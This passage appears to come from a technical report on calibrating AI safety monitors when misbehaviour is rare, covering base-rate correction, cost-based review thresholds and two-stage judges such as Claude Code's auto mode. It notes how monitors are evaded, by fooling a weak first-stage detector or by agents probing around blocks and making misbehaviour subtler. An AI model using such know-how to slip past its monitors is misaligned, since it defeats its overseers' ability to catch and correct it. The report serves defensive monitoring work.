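Very high scores need the most care. If a judge answers in whole percentages, its highest score short of certainty is 99%. Correcting for the base rate turns that score into 9%, so no corrected score can fall between 9% and 100%. Extra decimal places help only if they are accurate, which is hard to check. Among transcripts that deserve a score of 99.9%, only 1 in 1,000 is harmless, so a tester needs thousands of such transcripts to tell whether the score is right.

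### When nobody knows the base rate

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe this formula as well known and add a method for estimating the base rate from the scores themselves. The method relies on the fact that, across a population, the average of the correct probabilities equals the share of bad cases.

1. Take the base rate of the tuning set as a first guess.
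2. Correct every score as if the guess were the true base rate.
3. Average the corrected scores, and use the average as the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Consider the million transcripts from the report's first example, with a base rate of 0.1% and a monitor that flags 90% of bad transcripts and 1% of harmless ones. On a balanced set, a flag means a probability of 98.9% and no flag means 9.2%. Starting from 50%, the guesses are 10%, 2.1%, 0.93%, 0.59% and 0.44%, and they eventually settle at 0.1%. (With only two possible scores, the method ends at the same answer as the Rogan-Gladen correction.)

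Saerens and colleagues found that five rounds were enough in their main experiment. Here the fifth guess is still more than four times too high, so an operator looking for rare events should run the method for many more rounds.

Their experiments also involved much more common events. They trained small neural networks on artificial data with two equally common classes, then applied them to data with other proportions. When the true share of one class was 10%, the lowest they tried, the method estimated 14.7%, while the older approach, equivalent to Rogan-Gladen, estimated 18.1%. Correcting the scores with the estimated share raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they reached with the true share. An error of 4.7 percentage points does little harm when the true share is 10%, but it would make the estimate useless if the true share were 0.1%.

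The method is still in use. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes it as one of the two leading approaches of its kind, but says it is guaranteed to find the true base rate only if the judge is perfectly calibrated. According to *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019), a common way of calibrating scores can leave the average score for a class different from that class's true share. Because the method's estimate consists of averages, this bias carries directly into it.

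Both the correction and the estimate assume that only the base rate has changed. Suppose the monitor's false-positive rate is 1.2% in real use instead of the 1.0% measured in its test. The method treats the extra false alarms as bad transcripts, so its estimate of the base rate settles at 0.32%. It then gives each flagged transcript a 23% probability of being bad, when the correct figure is 7%.

An operator who knows the true base rate also needs to know the detector's error rates on the type of input it flagged. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested detectors for requests that seek help with cyberattacks. Many were *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. One of the weaker probes flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of ordinary prompts padded with very long stretches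 of code. It caught 90% of the short attacks and all of the long ones. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 81 for a short prompt and 1.2 for a long one. At a base rate of 0.1%, an operator who had tested the probe only on short prompts would give a flagged long prompt a 7.5% chance of being an attack, when the correct figure is 0.12%.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

Even a corrected score of 1.9% can justify human review, depending on how much time and money the review takes and what harm it might prevent.

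Suppose it costs $5 to review a transcript and $5,000 to miss a bad one. If a transcript has a probability *p* of being bad, leaving it unread costs $5,000 × *p* on average. A review is worthwhile when

$5,000 × *p* > $5

which means when *p* is above 0.1%. At 1.9%, leaving the transcript unread would cost $93 on average. The flag is 98% likely to be false and is still well worth raising.

In general, the threshold is the cost of a review divided by the loss that reviewing a bad transcript prevents. This example assumes that reviewers always recognise a bad transcript. If they recognise only half, reviewing a bad transcript prevents half as much loss on average, and the threshold doubles to 0.2%.

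At these costs, reviewing the 10,890 flags in the first example costs about $54,000 and prevents losses of $4.5 million. Reviewing the other 989,110 transcripts would cost $4.9 million and prevent losses of only $500,000.

In this example, the threshold of 0.1% equals the base rate, so a transcript is worth reviewing if its evidence favours misbehaviour even slightly. On a balanced test set, such evidence gives a score above 50%. An operator who flagged every uncorrected score above 50% would therefore flag the right transcripts, but only because the errors from ignoring the base rate and ignoring the costs cancel out. At a base rate of 0.01%, with the same 0.1% threshold, the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 10, and the right threshold on the uncorrected scores would be 91%.

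These dollar amounts are invented, and nobody has a reliable figure for the cost of missing serious sabotage. If a miss cost $5 million, the threshold would be 1 in a million and the operator would have to review every transcript, which it can't do. When reviewers' time is the limit, a better rule is to multiply each transcript's probability by the harm it might involve and review the transcripts with the highest results first.

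Designers sometimes implicitly decide how bad a missed attack is compared with a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates, with a weight of 50 on the share of ordinary prompts that the probe flagged and 5 on the share of attacks that it missed. Because the weights apply to rates and ordinary prompts greatly outnumber attacks, a missed attack counts for more than a false alarm despite its smaller weight. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack, one missed attack counts as much as about 100 false alarms. If 1 in 100,000 is, it counts as much as about 10,000.

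### Thresholds with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

An operator may prefer to limit false alarms directly. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, show how to choose a threshold that guarantees a limit. Their monitor follows a model's output as the model writes it and raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below the threshold. To set the threshold, the operator runs the monitor on *n* harmless outputs and chooses the most sensitive setting for which

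(false alarms + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ limit

With 999 harmless outputs and a limit of 1%, the monitor may raise at most nine false alarms.

This version of the guarantee holds on average over all the samples the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still lead to a threshold whose false-positive rate exceeds the limit. A stricter version calculates an upper confidence bound on the false-positive rate and keeps that bound below the limit, so that the threshold meets the limit with, say, 95% probability. It needs more data. For a limit of 0.1%, the first version requires at least 999 harmless outputs without a false alarm, and the stricter one requires about 3,000.

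Because the limit applies only to harmless outputs, it holds at any base rate. For the same reason, it guarantees nothing about precision. An operator who wants a certain precision has to translate it into a limit:

false-positive limit = true-positive rate × prior odds × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

If 0.1% of outputs are harmful and a monitor catches 90% of them, its false-positive rate must be at most 0.01% for 90% of its flags to be correct. Guaranteeing that limit requires a sample of at least 10,000 to 30,000 harmless outputs.

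Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on mathematical reasoning and on conversations in which people tried to draw harmful answers from a model, and both stayed within their limits. But one of these experiments used limits from 5% to 50%. At a base rate of 0.1%, a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of only 2%, even if it catches every true case.

A guarantee also can't make a weak judge useful, since a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies any limit. A monitor that relied on the safety classifier Llama Guard caught less than 80% of the harmful conversations in one collection. With a classifier trained for the task, the monitor caught nearly all of the harmful conversations in another collection.

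The harmless outputs in the sample must resemble those in real use. The easiest way to ensure this is to take a random sample of real traffic and treat all of it as harmless. Any bad outputs that the monitor flags will then count as false alarms. As long as the monitor flags bad outputs at least as often as harmless ones, this error can only make the threshold stricter than necessary. The same shortcut would make an estimate of the base rate useless.

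### Adding a second judge

With a single threshold, an operator can reduce false alarms only by missing more bad cases. The operator can also send flagged transcripts to a second judge. Suppose the second judge has the same error rates as the first and decides whether to flag a transcript only from its own reading of it.

| | Bad | Harmless | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
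| First judge flags | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Both flag, independent errors | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| Both flag, second judge repeats half the false alarms | 810 | 4,995 | 14% |

If the judges err independently, requiring both to flag a transcript raises precision from 8% to 89% but lowers the share of bad transcripts caught from 90% to 81%. A team reading 50 transcripts a week could review the transcripts both judges flagged in about four months, compared with four years for all of the first judge's flags.

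If the second judge repeats half of the first one's false alarms, precision rises only to 14%. The second judge flags 90% of the bad transcripts but also 50% of the harmless ones, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 instead of 90. At least half of the final flags would be right only if it repeated no more than about 8% of the false alarms. A tester should therefore measure the second judge's false-positive rate on harmless transcripts that the first judge has flagged, since these are the most likely to look like misbehaviour.

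The second judge also faces a base rate of 8%. If its prompt gives the 0.1% rate from before the filtering, it will answer 8% when the correct answer is 89%. If the prompt instead gives the base rate as 8% and adds that another monitor flagged the transcript, the judge may count that flag twice and give too high an answer.

### How independent second judges are

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this happens more with accurate models and with models from the same developer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of judges did worse than its best member because the weaker judges mostly voted the same way. Using a different model for the second review helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026), 52% of the defects reported by either of two reviews appeared in both when the same model did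 both reviews, compared with 37% to 46% when different models did.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied errors in two-stage judging. The first judge was Jev, a fast model that outputs probabilities but no text. Jev and three language models graded the same essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with about 50% expected if the errors had been independent. Combining Jev with one of the language models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

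These errors are disagreements with human graders, and some may reflect different grading conventions. On most of the collections with graded scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower marks than people did, and judges that share a stricter standard will appear to share errors. Still, the result is a good reason not to multiply two judges' likelihood ratios without checking whether their errors are independent.

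Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code gives a more encouraging result on a safety task. Its monitor has two stages that use the same model and input. The first immediately gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block an action, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured the error rates after each stage.

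| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage upheld about 89% of the first stage's correct flags and about 5% of its false alarms. Its decision to block therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 19, which multiplies the first stage's ratio of 11. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, about 1% of the actions the first stage flags are dangerous, compared with 17% of those the second stage then blocks.

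This doesn't show that the two stages err independently. Anthropic doesn't report how the second stage would perform alone, and it might also block about 0.4% of harmless actions if it read everything. In that case the first stage would only reduce the cost. The first stage is also instructed to be overcautious, so many of its false alarms are probably easy to clear.

The cases the second stage gets wrong are harder. In most of the missed dangerous actions that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Another judge reading the same conversation might well make the same mistake.

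### Cheap detectors as a first stage

When misbehaviour is rare, almost all of a monitor's computation goes to harmless cases, so a first stage that needs little computation can save a great deal. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested this at Anthropic on requests for help with biological weapons. Their probes reuse calculations that the main model performs anyway, so they add almost no computation. Using a probe as the first stage and a large classifier as the second cut computation more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance.

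Some of these combinations did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to uncorrelated errors, since the probe screened out some harmless requests that the large classifier would have flagged. This fits the idea that adding a judge that works differently helps more than adding a second copy of the same judge.

Kramár and colleagues used a different arrangement at Google, in which a probe classifies prompts with very high or very low scores and a language model classifies the rest. One combination with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Another, which sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, did better than either the probe or Flash alone. However, the margins of error are wide, and the weighted error includes many deliberately difficult prompts. When attacks are rare, letting a probe confirm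 them by itself is risky, because harmless prompts are so much more numerous that they may account for most of even its highest scores.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from real traffic for a later Anthropic system. An early version sent about 10% of traffic to its second stage. A filter that passes 10% of traffic can raise the base rate at most tenfold, so if 1 exchange in 100,000 was harmful, the base rate at the second stage was at most 1 in 10,000. The final version used a probe first and flagged 0.05% of traffic. Even if every flag was a false alarm, its false-positive rate was about 0.05%. Its precision is unknown because nobody has published the share of this traffic that was harmful.

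An attacker can evade a two-stage monitor by fooling only the weaker first detector, because requests that get past it never reach the better one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that their results come from attacks aimed at other systems. In the later work, testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final version and found no single technique that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

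The last stage is usually a person, and people also handle rare events poorly. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code reject 3% of requests for permission to run a command but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Differences of taste matter more for plans, which may explain much of the gap, but the gap also suggests that people examine proposals more carefully when there are fewer of them and more of them need changes. This is one reason to raise precision before a person reviews the flagged cases, even if that means missing a few more real ones.

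### Where the base rate should enter

All of these calculations apply the base rate after the judge has scored the evidence. An operator could instead put the base rate in the judge's prompt and use its answer without further adjustment.

The main argument for adding the base rate after the judge has answered is that the operator knows exactly how much weight it gets. Suppose the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 19 and the base rate is 0.1%, so the correct answer is 1.9%. A judge that reads the base rate in its prompt and gives it 40% of its proper weight, roughly as people did in the recent lawyer-engineer replication, will answer 55%. If the operator then applies the prior-shift correction, the result is 0.12%. The first figure is about 29 times too high and the second about 15 times too low, and an operator who doesn't know how much weight the judge gave the base rate can't tell which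 way to adjust.

Adding the base rate afterwards also makes it easy to change. With a better estimate, the operator can correct each old score with one multiplication, without running the judge again. Scores from different months or groups of users remain comparable, because they reflect only the evidence.

But a judge can't assess evidence without some idea of the setting. Uploading a company's code to the team's private repository is routine, while uploading it to a public one is a serious leak. After Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, Anthropic gave the monitor more information about the environment, including whether a repository is public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the monitor then caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

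This is a strong argument for giving the judge facts about the case, such as that the repository is public, which changes the likelihood ratio of an upload. It doesn't apply to base rates, because knowing that 1 transcript in 1,000 is bad doesn't change that ratio.

A better argument for stating the base rate in the prompt is that a judge's answer already contains a prior, which is unknown if the prompt doesn't supply one. If the true base rate is 0.1% and the judge's prior is that 10% of agents misbehave, an answer of 50% reflects a likelihood ratio of 9 and should be corrected to 0.9%. An operator who thinks the judge started from even odds will treat the same answer as no evidence and correct it to 0.1%.

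Calibration on labelled transcripts corrects for the judge's assumed base rate if the judge assumes the same rate every time. The operator looks up how often transcripts that the judge scored at 50% were bad in the test set, and doesn't need to know that the judge assumed 10%. Calibration works less well if the judge assumes different rates for different kinds of transcript, such as a higher rate for agents that handle money.

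### An experiment with explicit updating

One experiment compares the two approaches, though in forecasting instead of monitoring. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) built an agent that answers yes-or-no questions about future events. After each web search, the agent's language model writes a new probability and a summary of the evidence so far.

Murphy replaced the model's own updating with Bayes' rule for 80 of the questions. For each search result, Gemini 3 Flash rated how typical the result would be if the answer were yes, on a scale from 0 to 10. In a separate call, it gave a rating for no. The ratio of the two ratings (with 0.5 added to each to avoid dividing by zero) served as a likelihood ratio. The final probability came from

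log posterior odds = log prior odds + α × (sum of the log likelihood ratios)

where the prior was a prediction market's price if there was one and 50% otherwise. The factor α reduces the weight of the evidence. It is needed because search results often repeat one another, and adding them up as if they were independent counts the same news several times.

| Method | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Prior alone | 63.1 |
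| Bayes' rule, raw search results | 63.1 |
| Bayes' rule, best version | 65.7 |
| The model's own updating | 70.4 |

(The Brier Index is 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for always answering 50%.)

The best version used short summaries of the search results and showed the model the earlier evidence. Its best value of α was 0.35, so each result counted for about a third of what the ratings implied. With raw results and no other context, the best value was 0.05, so the evidence had almost no effect. Bayes' rule still did worse, even though Murphy gave it an advantage by choosing α on the same 80 questions.

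This counts against any plan to have a language model estimate likelihood ratios and use a formula for the rest, but much less against the prior-shift correction. The weak part of Murphy's method was the ratings, which were never calibrated against real outcomes. Asking the model for the likelihood ratio directly gave even worse results, often in the wrong direction. A monitor's operator can instead estimate the likelihood ratio from labelled transcripts, and needs only one score for each transcript, so there is no repeated evidence to add up.

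Murphy also tried putting priors in the forecasting agent's prompt. A market price improved the forecasts substantially, but a base rate for the type of question made almost no difference, which Murphy attributes to the agent finding better information through its searches. An agent that neglected the base rate would produce the same result, so this result doesn't show whether the agent used it.

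### Which base rate applies

One of the agent's forecasts shows a problem that both approaches share. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the agent started at 50%, found that attempts to rename places succeed less than 1% of the time, and dropped to 5%. It then found that the US president had ordered this change and that Google Maps had adopted it, and it rose to 65%. The base rate for renaming attempts was probably correct, but few of those attempts had a president behind them. (The agent finally answered 28%, after noticing that the site uses static map images. The site didn't make the change in time.)

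Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes its traditional form as an obstacle to estimating a single probability. Every case belongs to many populations, each with its own base rate.

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, included this in a wider criticism of research into base-rate neglect. Koehler argued that people almost always use base rates to some extent, and that experimenters were too quick to call their answers wrong. Koehler also considered it inappropriate to apply Bayes' rule without checking its assumptions or asking what the decision-maker is trying to achieve. Real base rates are also often ambiguous, unreliable and unstable. A commentary, *Probabilistic fallacies* (1996), adds that people who seem to neglect a base rate may have a different population in mind.

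A monitor's operator knows how it sampled its transcripts and can make its goals explicit by setting a cost-based threshold. Choosing which base rate to use is harder. Suppose 0.1% of all transcripts are bad, but the rate is 1% among those in which the agent could run system commands. A balanced-set score of 0.95 then becomes a 1.9% probability that the transcript is bad with the first base rate and 16% with the second.

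The narrower population uses more of what the operator knows, but if the judge has already raised its score because the agent could run system commands, using the higher base rate counts that fact twice. To avoid this, the operator has to calibrate the scores separately for transcripts with and without such access. Each further division also leaves fewer cases from which to estimate the base rate. If an operator has checked 1,000 transcripts of some kind and found nothing bad, the base rate for that kind could still be as high as 0.3%.

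Even if the base rate goes in the prompt, someone still has to choose which figure to use. The prompt could list several and let the judge choose, and a good judge might choose sensibly, but the operator would then have no record of which base rate went into each score.

### Base rates that react to the monitor

A monitor can also change the base rate. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and lets it try another way, until it has been blocked three times in a row or twenty times in a session. The agent's next action may be safer than usual if it accepts the limit, or more dangerous if it is looking for a way around it. An operator with enough data could measure a separate base rate for actions that follow a block. Harmless actions may also look more suspicious after a block, because an agent that can't take the usual route will do something less usual.

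People or agents that learn what the monitor looks for cause a worse problem. Suppose the true base rate stays at 0.1%, but the bad cases become subtler and the monitor catches 45% of them instead of 90%. Among a million transcripts, reviewers will confirm 450 bad cases instead of 900. An operator who still assumes a true-positive rate of 90% will conclude that the base rate has fallen to 0.05%. If the operator lowers its prior to match, every corrected score will drop by about half, and a fixed threshold will let through even more of the subtler cases.

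A base rate applied outside the judge is easy to update, but this is also a risk because a wrong estimate immediately affects every score. The same wrong figure in the prompt would do less damage if the judge mostly ignored it. In either case, the operator needs to know whether misbehaviour has become rarer or only harder to detect, and can't tell which from the monitor's flags alone. The operator could measure the current true-positive rate by regularly hiding known bad transcripts in the traffic, as long as someone keeps writing new ones that are as subtle as the real cases.
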